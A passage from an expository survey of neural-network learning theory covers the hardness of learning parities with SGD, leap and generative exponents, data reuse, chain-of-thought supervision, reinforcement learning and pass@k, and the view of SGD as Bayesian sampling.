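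Whether a network can learn the full parity depends on how its random starting weights are drawn. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that a two-layer ReLU network learns it perfectly in a polynomial number of steps if each hidden weight starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the weights start from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution instead, noisy gradient descent does no better than guessing in any polynomial number of steps. This negative result holds for every parity of at least half the bits.

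Weights of +1 and −1 help because they let a hidden unit count the positions where its weights differ from the input. If the input bits are also written as +1 and −1, the unit's weighted sum is n minus twice that count. Flipping one input bit changes the count by one and reverses the parity, so the sum determines the parity once the weights are known.

For example, a ReLU with four inputs and every weight equal to +1 outputs 4 when no input is −1, a case with parity +1. It outputs 2 in the four cases where exactly one input is −1, which have parity −1, and 0 in the other eleven cases. The average of the parity times the output is (4 − 8)/16 = −¼. With 100 inputs, the average is still about −0.04. By comparison, a random secret among 100 bits typically changes the average gradient by about one part in 10¹⁵.

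A single step of gradient descent is then enough. Let c be the average just calculated. For a unit with other weights w, each +1 or −1, the average is c times the parity of w, which is the product of those weights. Suppose the output weights start at zero and the loss is minus the label times the output. The first step makes each output weight proportional to c times the parity of that unit's w. The network's output on an input x is now the sum of the units' outputs, each multiplied by its output weight. With enough random units, this sum is close to a positive multiple of c² times the parity of x, so its sign is correct.

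Abbe and colleagues prove that a number of units proportional to n⁴ is enough, or n² if the units' output has an upper limit. They prove that SGD succeeds with any batch size, though it needs more steps. The result extends to parities that leave out a fixed number of bits, but the number of units they use is then multiplied by further powers of n.

With Gaussian weights, such as 0.7 and −1.3, the weighted sum no longer counts differences. Shoshani and Shamir prove that the average squared correlation between a parity of k bits and whether the sum is positive is below 6e^(−k/4). At k = 100, the typical correlation is therefore less than 0.00001, compared with about 0.04 for the full parity with weights of +1 and −1.

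They use this to prove that noisy gradient descent on two-layer ReLU networks fails for every fixed parity that depends on enough bits. The gradient is so small at nearly all settings of the weights that training is almost entirely a random walk driven by the added noise. The walk has no preferred direction, so it is very unlikely to reach the few places where the gradient is large, such as the one with equal weights on all the relevant bits and zero on the rest. The proof needs Gaussian noise and the same simple loss as above to ensure that the walk favors no direction.

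This theorem is also weak at ordinary sizes. With 100 bits, 101 hidden units, a noise level of 0.01 and a million steps, it applies only to parities of about 1,100 bits or more, so it covers no parity of the 100 input bits.

Training succeeds with starting weights of +1 and −1, but a modest change to those weights can make it fail, even when the optimizer, network and data stay the same. Abbe and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the weights and prove that the network still learns the full parity if the noise has a standard deviation of up to order 1/n. They report that learning fails once the standard deviation exceeds some constant, although they omit part of the proof, and they leave the range in between open.

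### The popular version of the parity result

Abbe and Sandon's universality theorem shows that SGD with one example per step can learn a random parity in polynomial time on a polynomial-size network. The designer fixes the network and its starting weights before anyone picks the secret. This contradicts a popular version of the parity result, which is that no polynomial-size network can learn a random parity by SGD in polynomial time, whatever its architecture, batch size, learning rate and starting weights. That version is much broader than any of the impossibility theorems.

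The argument is right that the secret barely affects the average gradient, and that the random error of a batch is far larger than this effect. The mistake is to treat that sampling error as meaningless noise, like the gadget's random replies in the treasure hunt. Those replies have nothing to do with the treasure, but the error in a batch comes from labeled examples, which are full of information about the secret. Only rounding or added noise can hide that information.

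The popular claim already assumes a random secret, a network of polynomial size and a polynomial number of steps. To make it true for every architecture and every choice of starting weights, we need to add three assumptions:

1. Each update depends on the data only through an average over a batch of fresh examples.
2. Rounding or added noise hides the individual examples. It is enough that bρ² exceeds C · log(Tp/δ), or that (JF/σ)(1/m + CP)^(1/4) is close to zero.
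3. The slopes have a limit, so that a designer can't defeat the rounding or noise by making the signal enormous.

With rounding, the claim follows from the SQ bound, which rules out success in polynomially many steps at polynomial precision. If the secret has only k bits, the same argument works only if the number of size-k subsets grows faster than every polynomial. For a fixed secret, we also need an assumption about the starting weights, such as symmetry or a Gaussian distribution.

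Some popular versions of the argument specify cross-entropy, a common classification loss, whereas Abbe and Sandon's construction uses squared error. The argument still fails, because it treats sampling error the same way for both losses.

None of this makes it likely that an ordinary network would learn a random parity of 100 bits. Most engineers use small batches, fairly precise gradients and random starting weights, and no theorem here fully covers that combination. Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD with one example per step fails on parities if the starting weights and every update contain enough random noise, the slopes stay within limits, and the learning rate is small enough for the number of steps. They also conjecture a more general rule for layered networks with Gaussian starting weights. If the average squared correlation between the target and an untrained network's output shrinks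 faster than every inverse polynomial in n, they expect both GD and SGD to fail in polynomial time, even without added noise.

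## How learning in stages and reusing data lower the cost

How long SGD takes to find three relevant bits among many depends on which other terms the target contains. If bits are written as +1 and −1, the parity of the first three is their product, x₁x₂x₃. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, called a staircase, depends on the same three bits. A learner with unlimited computing time would need about as many examples for one function as for the other. But ordinary SGD learns the staircase much faster, because each term it learns helps it find the bit that the next term adds.

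### How one term exposes the next

In the earlier sparse-parity calculation for a single ReLU, each step raised a weight in proportion to the average of the label times that weight's bit, counting inputs that leave the ReLU off as zero. The table shows this average at three idealized stages of training.

| Target | Unit is on when | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Any other bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
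| Staircase | always | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staircase | x₁ = +1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Staircase | x₁ = x₂ = +1 | ½ | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| x₁x₂x₃ alone | always | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁x₂x₃ alone | x₁ = +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁x₂x₃ alone | x₁ = x₂ = +1 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | 0 |

With the staircase, only the first weight grows at the start. As it grows, x₁ starts to affect whether the unit is on. When x₁ is +1, the staircase equals 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, so x₂ now correlates with the label by itself and its weight grows too. When x₁ and x₂ are both +1, the staircase equals 2 + x₃, so x₃ also correlates with the label by itself. With the product alone, no weight starts to grow until the unit already depends on two of the three relevant bits.

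A real network starts with random weights, so even the product pushes its relevant weights slightly, as any sparse parity does. For three bits among 1,000, this push is about one part in a thousand, while the push on the staircase's first bit doesn't shrink as the number of inputs grows.

### Leap complexity

Many functions fall between these two extremes. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, write the target as a sum of products and put the products in order, counting how many new inputs each one introduces. The largest of these counts, for the order that makes it smallest, is the leap complexity:

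Leap = min over orders, max over i, of |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|,

where Sᵢ is the set of inputs in the i-th product. The staircase has leap 1 and x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2, because its second term introduces two bits at once.

For a target of leap L with d inputs, Abbe and colleagues predict that SGD using one fresh example per step needs about d^max(L−1, 1) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, the product of six bits should take about 10¹⁰ steps. Adding the product of the first three bits to the target should lower this to about 10⁴, and adding the full staircase of terms should lower it to about 100. Methods that only fit weights on features fixed in advance need on the order of 10¹² examples in all three cases.

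The prediction is a conjecture about fully connected networks with rotationally symmetric starting weights, for targets that depend on a fixed number of inputs, excluding some rare combinations of coefficients. Abbe and colleagues prove a version for certain polynomials of normally distributed inputs, using a two-layer network whose layers they train one after the other. In an experiment with 100 bits and 300 hidden units, they trained both layers together on a target whose four terms introduced one, four, four and five new bits. The error fell in four drops with long flat stretches between them, and the waiting times roughly matched the prediction.

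### One hidden direction

The same kind of exponent appears in a simpler setting, the single-index model. Here the inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve, and the label depends on them through one weighted sum:

y = σ(θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d) + noise.

The weights θ form a hidden direction of length 1, and σ is called the link function. In principle, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to find the direction, but the proof relies on a brute-force search through candidate directions.

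The difficulty for SGD depends on how σ breaks down into Hermite polynomials. The first four are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. When z follows the bell curve, these polynomials are uncorrelated with one another, and any reasonable link function is a constant plus a weighted sum of them and their higher-degree relatives. The information exponent p is the lowest degree that appears in the sum:

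p = min{k ≥ 1 : E[σ(z) · He_k(z)] ≠ 0},

where He_k is the Hermite polynomial of degree k. Any link function that always rises has p = 1. The function z² has p = 2, because its average product with z is zero, and z³ − 3z has p = 3.

Learning starts slowly when the exponent p is high. Let m be the overlap between the learned direction and the hidden one, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. A random starting direction has an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, explain that the pull towards the hidden direction is proportional to m^(p−1), which at this starting point is about 0.001 for p = 3 and 0.00003 for p = 4.

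Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved that when p is above 2, SGD that uses each example once needs about d^(p−1) examples. With a learning rate of γ, the pull takes about d^((p−2)/2)/γ steps to produce a substantial overlap. The noise in single examples forces γ down to about d^(−p/2), which brings the number of steps, and therefore of examples, to about d^(p−1).

### Correlational queries

Researchers had another reason to think that p limits gradient training. With squared error, as in the parity calculation, the average gradient depends on the target only through correlations between the label and the slopes of the output. These correlations, called correlational queries, have the form E[y · φ(x)], where φ is a function of the input. They are a restricted kind of statistical query, since a general one may average any function of x and y.

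*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) describes the lower bound for this class. If the replies to a correlational learner's queries can be wrong by more than about d^(−p/4), the learner needs exponentially many queries. An average over N examples is typically off by about 1/√N, so the bound suggests that a feasible learner needs at least about d^(p/2) examples. A variant of SGD that smooths the loss over nearby weights needs only about this many examples.

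Converting the tolerance into a number of examples relies on a rule of thumb, because the theorem allows worst-case errors, while sampling errors are random. Many people still read the result as a barrier for SGD on squared error. Abbe and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that reusing data would lower the number of examples only to about d^max(L/2, 1), which matches the correlational bound.

### Changing the labels first

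A learner that isn't restricted to correlational queries can transform the labels before it looks for correlations. Suppose the labels are exactly z³ − 3z, where z is the hidden weighted sum. Their average product with z is E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0. But if we cube the labels, the average product is

E[(z³ − 3z)³ · z] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

If we multiply each input by the cube of its label and average, we get a vector that points along the hidden direction. Cubing the labels lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1.

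No transformation of the labels can lower the exponent of z⁴ − 6z² + 3 to 1. The function is even, meaning z and −z have the same label, so no function of the label can correlate with z. Squaring the labels makes them correlate with z² − 1, which lowers the exponent from 4 to 2.

The lowest information exponent that any transformation T of the labels can produce is the generative exponent,

p* = min over T of the information exponent of T(y).

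Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) introduced p* in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*. They proved that every polynomial-time SQ algorithm needs at least about d^(p*/2) examples, and gave an efficient algorithm that needs about d^max(1, p*/2). The gap between p and p* can be very large. *Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) shows that p* is 2 for every even polynomial and 1 for every other polynomial, whatever its degree.

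### Using the same example twice

SGD can carry out such a transformation by taking two steps on the same example, without any change to the loss or the labels.

Consider a single unit whose weights start at zero, and let s(u) be the slope of its output when its weighted sum is u. We can ignore the part of the gradient that doesn't involve the label. If s(0) = 1 and the learning rate is η, the first step sets the weights to ηyx. On the same example, the unit's weighted sum is now ηy times the squared length of x, which is close to d. With η = 1/d, the sum is therefore about y, and the second step adds

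η · y · s(y) · x.

If the slope is s(u) = 1 + u + u², this equals η(y + y² + y³)x. The update now contains the cubed label, which is what z³ − 3z requires. If the second step used a fresh example, its label would only multiply the update, as in a correlational query.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) first showed this effect in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*. In simulations with 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples, they trained a single ReLU on the target z³ − 3z. After two steps on the same batch, the unit clearly overlapped with the hidden direction, but with a fresh batch at each step it learned nothing. Both methods failed on z⁴ − 6z² + 3. The paper proves that for even targets, when the batch size is proportional to the number of inputs d, no fixed number of steps is enough as d grows.

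Two other groups then independently proved results for longer training that refute the 2023 conjecture. Arnaboldi and colleagues showed that taking two steps on each example produces a substantial overlap after about d examples when p* = 1, and about d log² d when p* = 2, if the transformation can be a polynomial. Lee and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained on reused batches reaches a low prediction error on any polynomial link function, using a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than d. To prove this, they train the layers separately and use specially chosen activation functions.

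The table compares the growth rates for d = 1,000, with constant factors left out.

| Link function | p | p* | SGD, one step per example | Correlational bound | SGD, two steps per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² = 1 million | d^1.5 ≈ 32,000 | d = 1,000 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d³ = 1 billion | d² = 1 million | d log² d ≈ 48,000 |

Some existing optimizers already take double steps of this kind. Extragradient methods and sharpness-aware minimization move the weights a short way, compute a second gradient there, and use it for the actual update. So in this setting, the choice of optimizer in the narrow sense changes how the cost grows with the number of inputs. The experiments with EGD on parities did not establish this. But Arnaboldi and colleagues don't claim that their method is better than ordinary training. They expect SGD to gain the same advantage when it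 meets an example again in a later epoch, as long as the examples in between don't disturb what SGD stored in the weights the first time.

### Targets that stay hard

Transforming the labels doesn't help with parities. The label y is always +1 or −1, so any function of it can be written as a + by, which correlates with the input only if y already does.

With bell-curve inputs, this makes the product z₁z₂z₃ much easier to learn than its sign. The size of the product gives extra information, because when a label is large, z₁ is probably far from zero. Squaring the labels reveals this relationship, since the average of (z₁z₂z₃)² · (z₁² − 1) is 2. Arnaboldi and colleagues found that double steps learned the product in about d log d steps, and showed that the sign stays hard to learn even with repeated data.

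An easier term can help here too. In simulations, SGD with two steps per example quickly learned the target z₁⁴ − 6z₁² + 3 + sign(z₁z₂z₃). It found z₁ from the polynomial and then used it to find z₂ and z₃. SGD with one step per example can't use this staircase efficiently, because the polynomial and sign terms have information exponents of 4 and 3.

Low exponents don't guarantee that learning is easy in practice either. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that heavy noise can create a large gap between what the data determine and what efficient algorithms can find, even when these measures look favorable.

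### The learning rate can decide the regime

Taking two steps on each example is not enough if the first step is too small. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) show this with a two-layer network in *From Information to Generative Exponent*. For each example, their algorithm updates the output weight a with learning rate η, then uses the new value to update the hidden weights. The new output weight is a plus ηy times the unit's output. The second update multiplies this weight by y, so it contains one term proportional to y and another proportional to ηy².

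If η is small, the first term dominates and the squared label has no useful effect. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs

min(d^(p−1), d^max(p₂−1, 1)/η²)

examples, where p₂ is the information exponent of the squared label. For z³ − 3z, p₂ is 2, so this is the smaller of d² and d/η². With 1,000 inputs, the change comes at η = 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. At η = 0.01 the formula gives a million examples, at 0.1 it gives 100,000, and at 1 it gives 1,000. A simulation with 50 inputs showed the same pattern, in which η made no difference until it passed a threshold, after which the number of examples fell in proportion to 1/η².

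Tsiolis and colleagues prove a similar transition for two consecutive steps on the hidden weights. For polynomial targets, a learning rate of about 1/d in the first step can bring the number of examples needed close to d, but with a rate below about d^(−(p+1)/2), the number goes back up to d^(p−1).

The learning rate has this effect only when the algorithm uses each example twice. If it uses each example once, there is no y² term to enlarge, so changing the learning rate can't change the regime. The theorem also assumes bell-curve inputs, one hidden direction, polynomial activation functions that suit the target, and a second learning rate as large as the proof allows. Success here means substantial overlap with the hidden direction, although Tsiolis and colleagues extend the result to accurate predictions.

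### An open question about full-batch training

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. Tsiolis and colleagues point out that the best guarantees for gradient flow on squared error still depend on the information exponent. They find this puzzling because gradient flow on a fixed data set reuses every example at every moment, so one might expect it to need about as few examples as SGD with double steps. They take this as a sign that step size matters.

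These guarantees are upper bounds, so gradient flow may need far fewer examples than anyone has proved. Dandi and colleagues expect it to benefit from reusing data, because the weights gradually become correlated with the particular examples in the data set. Each tiny step transforms the labels only slightly, but these effects could add up over many steps. Lee and colleagues also trained a ReLU network on z³ − 3z by ordinary gradient descent, using the same batch for 16,384 steps with a learning rate of 1/d. The network reached a low error on new data with roughly d training examples. This is encouraging for gradient flow, but the steps were not infinitely small, and nobody has yet proved which exponent applies in the limit.

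### Why the lower bound did not apply

The lower bound for correlational queries is still correct. The mistake was to apply it to SGD in general because a single gradient of the squared error has the form of a correlational query. Two consecutive steps on the same example, taken together, do not have that form, because the first step changes the weights at which SGD computes the second gradient.

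Abbe and colleagues noted in 2023 that their lower bounds cover noisy gradient descent on averages over all possible data, not SGD on single examples. For SGD that takes one step per example, the d^(p−1) figure comes from Ben Arous and colleagues' direct analysis of that algorithm, so it doesn't depend on the comparison with correlational queries. Neither theorem covers training that goes over its data more than once, as most real training does.

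## What a trained system can do that its training could not find directly

The lower bounds for parities limit what gradient updates can learn from labeled examples, not which algorithms a network can run after training. A language model that has learned algebra and programming from other material can take a list of parity examples, write down the equations and solve them without any change to its weights. The bounds don't apply because the model receives each example in full as input instead of an average over many. In this respect it resembles the networks that Abbe and Sandon built to run a learning program, except that nobody built the program into it.

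### A language model finds the hidden subset

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on this kind of task. In one test, each string had 100 bits, and its label was the parity of ten of them. The researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking 100 labeled strings and asked for a short Python function that reproduced the labels. The prompt didn't mention parities. The model, which could run code as it worked, proposed up to five programs, and the researchers kept the one that made the fewest mistakes on another 100 labeled strings. That program labeled all 10,000 test strings correctly. A log of the model's reasoning on this task shows that it found the ten bits by solving a system of linear equations modulo 2.

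Luck can't explain this, since a program that guesses has about a 10⁻³⁰ chance of matching all 100 held-back labels. The table compares other methods on the same problem.

| Method | Accuracy on new strings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking writes a program and can run code | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a program and can run code | 100% |
| GPT-5-Thinking writes a program but can't run code | 50.4% |
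| GPT-5-Thinking can run code but gives labels, not a program | 79% |
| GPT-5-Thinking can run code and builds a machine-learning model (AIDE-ML) | 49.2% |
| Three networks with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, trained from scratch on 200 examples | 50.3% to 51.3% |
| A network with 75 million weights, trained from scratch on 100,000 examples | 50.7% |

Running code probably matters because elimination on 100 equations can take up to a million operations, too many for a model to write out without a mistake. More surprisingly, the same model with the same tools did no better than guessing when run in AIDE-ML, which steers it towards standard machine-learning methods that return a trained predictor. The smallest network fit 99.8% of its 100,000 training labels but learned nothing that helped it label new strings. Singhal and colleagues call this kind of training SGD, although the optimizer was AdamW,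 a variant of Adam.

They explain the failure of gradient training with a lower bound of about √N/2ᵇ fresh examples, where N is the number of subsets and b is the number of bits to which the computer rounds each slope. Here √N is about four million, so with 16-bit slopes the bound is only about 64 examples, ignoring constant factors. It therefore can't explain why 100,000 examples were not enough. Barak and colleagues' finding that training time climbs steeply with the number of relevant input bits is a better guide.

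The model could succeed only if it tried the right kind of program. In another task, the label was the parity of the output bits of SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. SHA-256 is public, so a program of a few lines could compute every label. But nothing in the examples suggests SHA-256, and GPT-5-Thinking scored 50.1%, about the same as guessing. Singhal and colleagues expect their method to need more examples and more attempts as the right program becomes longer or less familiar to the model.

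### Splitting a parity into steps

Gradient descent can itself learn a large parity if the training data include the intermediate steps. Language models often write out such steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

Suppose each of 16 bits is written as +1 or −1, and only eight of them matter. The parity of those eight bits is their product, which can be computed with seven multiplications. Four multiply the relevant bits in pairs, for instance x₁x₄, two multiply those four results in pairs, and the last multiplies the remaining two numbers. Each multiplication is an XOR of two earlier values.

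Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, study a network for this task. At each step, the network takes a weighted average z of the earlier values and applies a fixed function that equals 1 at z = ±1 and −1 at z = 0. If the weight is split equally between the right two values, the function gives their product, because two equal values average to 1 or −1 and two different values average to 0. Training only has to find which two values to average.

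At the start the weights are equal, so z is the plain average of all the earlier values. Near zero, the slope of the curve is proportional to z. The part of the gradient that favors one value x_j over another because of the label is then proportional to the average of

label × z × x_j.

When the label is x₁x₄ and j = 1, multiplying the label by x₁ leaves x₄. Since x₄ makes up one sixteenth of z, the average is 1/16. The average is also 1/16 for bit 4 and zero for every other bit. The later steps work the same way if the network receives the correct results of the earlier ones.

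| Label | Earlier values to choose from | Average for the right values | Average for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| First product of two bits | 16 | 1/16 | 0 |
| First product of two results | 20 | 1/20 | 0 |
| Final product, with steps | 22 | 1/22 | 0 |
| Final product, without steps | 16 | 0 | 0 |

With 10,000 examples, the sampling error in these averages is about 0.0025, far below 1/16. Without the steps, the first power of z in the curve that could help is z⁷, for which the average is 7!/16⁷, or about 0.00002. With 64 bits of which 32 matter, the 1/16 becomes 1/64 and the 0.00002 becomes about 10⁻²².

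### One update instead of a hopeless search

Kim and Suzuki's network is a single-layer transformer that runs repeatedly on its own output. Its attention uses only the positions of earlier values to determine which ones to average. All the trainable weights start at zero.

Kim and Suzuki's first theorem extends the earlier parity bound, for training without intermediate steps, from averages over all possible inputs to averages over a finite data set. When the number of relevant bits is proportional to the total number of bits d, and the data set is exponentially large, exponentially small errors in the gradient can prevent any polynomial number of updates from doing better than a constant answer. Oddly, the guarantee of failure is weaker for smaller data sets, because two different parities are slightly correlated by chance on a small sample, which limits how well the errors can hide the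 secret set of relevant bits. The abstract applies the result to "any finite-precision gradient-based algorithm", which is too broad because the theorem lets the errors take whatever values best hide the secret. Kim and Suzuki acknowledge that SGD can learn parities in Abbe and Sandon's construction.

If the training data includes the intermediate steps, slightly more than d² examples and a single update are enough to learn any parity, for sufficiently large d. The update raises the weights on the correct two positions for each step and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

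The size of the gap this proves depends on the size of the data set. With exponentially many examples, training with steps needs one update, while training without them needs more than any polynomial number. With about d^(11+ε) examples, where ε is any positive number, the proof shows only that training without steps needs more than about d^(ε/4) gradient evaluations. For d = 100 and ε = 1, this guarantees only that training on about 10²⁴ examples needs more than about three evaluations. The experiments and the calculation above are stronger evidence of a large gap at ordinary sizes.

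The one-update result relies on teacher forcing, which gives the network the correct results of earlier steps during training, so it can learn all the steps at the same time. It uses its own results only after training. Without teacher forcing, an untrained step outputs a number close to −1 whatever the input, so the steps that depend on it have nothing to learn from. Kim and Suzuki add a filter that blanks out the later steps until the earlier ones give informative results, and they round the weights to whole numbers after each update. The network then learns one level of products at a time and needs log₂ k updates for k relevant bits, or three when k is eight. The loss still compares every step with its correct value, so this version also needs the intermediate labels.

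In the experiments, the networks trained on 100,000 strings of 64 bits by full-batch gradient descent. With 32 relevant bits, the network trained only on the final labels never did better than a constant answer. A second network, trained on the intermediate labels without teacher forcing or the filter, improved at the early steps, but its errors accumulated and it never learned the final answer. With either teacher forcing or the filter, the network solved the problem.

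### The teacher's knowledge

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) had already proved a similar result for a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. Starting from random weights, the network learns the parity of half the input bits in a polynomial number of SGD updates with teacher forcing. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of a mistake at each step, so seven steps with a 1% error rate each give a wrong answer at most 7% of the time.

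Wies and colleagues also trained a transformer the size of BERT, a widely used language model, on 32-bit strings. It learned the parity easily when the training data included the intermediate steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates.

Their main theorem covers every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, not only parities. Each such function has a circuit of polynomial size, made of gates with a few inputs each. If the training data include the output of every gate, the recurrent network can learn the function in polynomial time. Under standard assumptions, these functions include some that no efficient learner can predict from inputs and final outputs alone.

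This is consistent with the cryptographic results because the intermediate labels reveal the secret. A teacher needs the key to write down the gates' outputs for a pseudorandom function, and those outputs show how the key acts on each input. Similarly, a column of labels equal to x₁x₄ reveals that bits 1 and 4 are in the secret subset. The steps help so much because they come from somebody who has already solved the problem. People have provided such steps for much of mathematics by publishing worked solutions, but this help isn't available for a problem that nobody has solved. Wies and colleagues leave open how much a learner could gain from only a few intermediate labels.

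### When no sampled answer is right

Reinforcement learning does away with the labels for the steps. The model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. If p is the probability that a sampled solution is correct, and π(s) is the probability that the model writes solution s, then the gradient of p is

∇p = p · E[∇ log π(s) | s is correct].

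Because the gradient contains the factor p, it is almost zero when the model almost never succeeds, however useful the rare correct solution would be.

GRPO, a popular method, samples a group of solutions to each problem. As *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it compares each reward with the group's average and uses the spread of the rewards to set the scale:

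advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation.

Suppose a group has eight solutions, each earning a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If only one is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct solution gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38, so training moves the model towards the correct one. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the group contributes nothing to training. The same happens if all eight are correct.

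| Chance that one solution is correct | Chance that a group of eight contains a correct one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 125,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 125 billion |

A better optimizer can't make up for this, because SGD, Adam and Muon would all receive a gradient of zero from the reward.

Frequent rewards can be useless for learning too. If the task is to output the parity of a hidden subset of random bits, a model that has almost the right subset earns the reward no more often than one that guesses.

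Training on easier problems can help a system learn to solve harder ones. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a simple transformer that has to follow a path through a graph, a set of points joined by links. The transformer can't solve the task without writing out intermediate steps, but the reward depends only on the final answer. They prove that policy gradient training still teaches it to move from point to point, provided enough of the training examples need only a few steps. The method it learns also works on longer paths. If the share of these simple examples shrinks to zero, learning becomes infeasible. This resembles the staircase functions, where learning each term helps SGD find the next, but here the easy cases are separate problems rather than parts of one target.

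### Does reinforcement learning extend a model's reach?

Researchers dispute whether this kind of training teaches language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. They usually measure the difference by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%. But with 100 samples per problem, the base model solves both almost every time, while the trained model still solves only one, so pass@100 has fallen from 99% to 50%.

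According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Yue and colleagues (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning often raises pass@1 but doesn't raise pass@k at large k, and sometimes lowers pass@k there. On this view, the training mostly shifts probability towards solutions that the base model could already find. The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why, since the algorithm has nothing to reinforce on problems that the model never solves.

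*ProRL* (2025) replied that reinforcement learning does expand what a model can do if training continues for long enough. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a group of studies that support this view, in which pass@k rose substantially after training.

Pass@k has weaknesses as a test of ability. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses will include it 63% of the time, so a success at large k may involve no sound reasoning. Also, unless the sampling method excludes unlikely words, a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so with unlimited samples every model would solve every problem that has a written solution. Calling a problem "beyond the base model" is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of samples.

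That qualification allows for real gains. Suppose a problem needs five steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts, and 1,000 samples would include a solution only about 1% of the time. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time. In practice this is a new ability, although the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that training on sub-tasks the model can already solve works this way, producing longer solutions that were absent from the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* likewise claims that a curriculum can take a model past its base, and that the hardest problems need some outside structure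 before rewards become informative.

These claims are compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding, which concerned standard training without such help. They also fit Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem, in which the outcome depends on the supply of simple examples. Whether reinforcement learning adds an ability may therefore depend less on the update rule than on which problems the model practices and in what order.

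*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) looks for the source of the gain within individual solutions. It takes one model trained by reinforcement learning and intervenes on its base model as that model works on hard competition problems, to separate the effect of the opening words from that of later ones. Its subtitle attributes the gain to "a few decisions the base model would not make". If other models behave the same way, both sides are partly right, because a base model could carry out most of a solution and still fail at the few choices the solution depends on.

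## Whether gradient descent approximates Bayesian inference

Many settings of a large network's weights fit the same training data. According to one influential hypothesis, SGD returns a network much like one drawn at random from all those that fit. The architecture would then determine what a network learns, because it determines how many weight settings produce each function, and the optimizer would affect little apart from speed.

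### Prior, posterior and volume

To illustrate a random draw, we can take the single threshold unit from the XOR example, write its two input bits as +1 and −1, and draw both weights and the threshold from the same bell curve. Each function the unit can compute occupies a region in the space of weights and thresholds. The function's prior, P(f), is the probability that a random draw lands in that region, which equals the region's volume weighted by the bell curve.

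| Function | Prior of each |
|---|---|
| Always 0, always 1, and the four that copy or reverse one bit | 10.8% |
| The eight of the "and" or "or" type | 4.4% |
| XOR and "both bits equal" | 0 |

The no free lunch theorems give every function equal weight, but random weights favor the simplest ones even in this tiny network.

Training data rule out some functions. The posterior is what remains of the prior, rescaled to add up to 1:

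P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits all the data S, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the total prior of the functions that fit. Suppose the data give (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) the label 0. Only "always 0" and "and" fit, and their posteriors are 71% and 29%. One can sample from the posterior by guess-and-check, which means drawing random weights again and again until a set fits the data. If SGD were a perfect Bayesian sampler, it would also end at "always 0" in 71% of runs.

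The volume hypothesis is closely related to the hypothesis that gradient descent approximates Bayesian inference. It holds that, among weights that fit the training data, those that also predict new data well take up much more volume than those that don't. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the two hypotheses make similar predictions.

### A million trained networks

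The best-known evidence comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020). In their main experiment, they trained a million networks from different random weights to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs and learned from 10,000 digits, and they stopped training each one once it made no errors on those digits. They defined a network's function by the labels it gave to 100 other digits, which allows about 10³⁰ different functions, and counted how often each function appeared.

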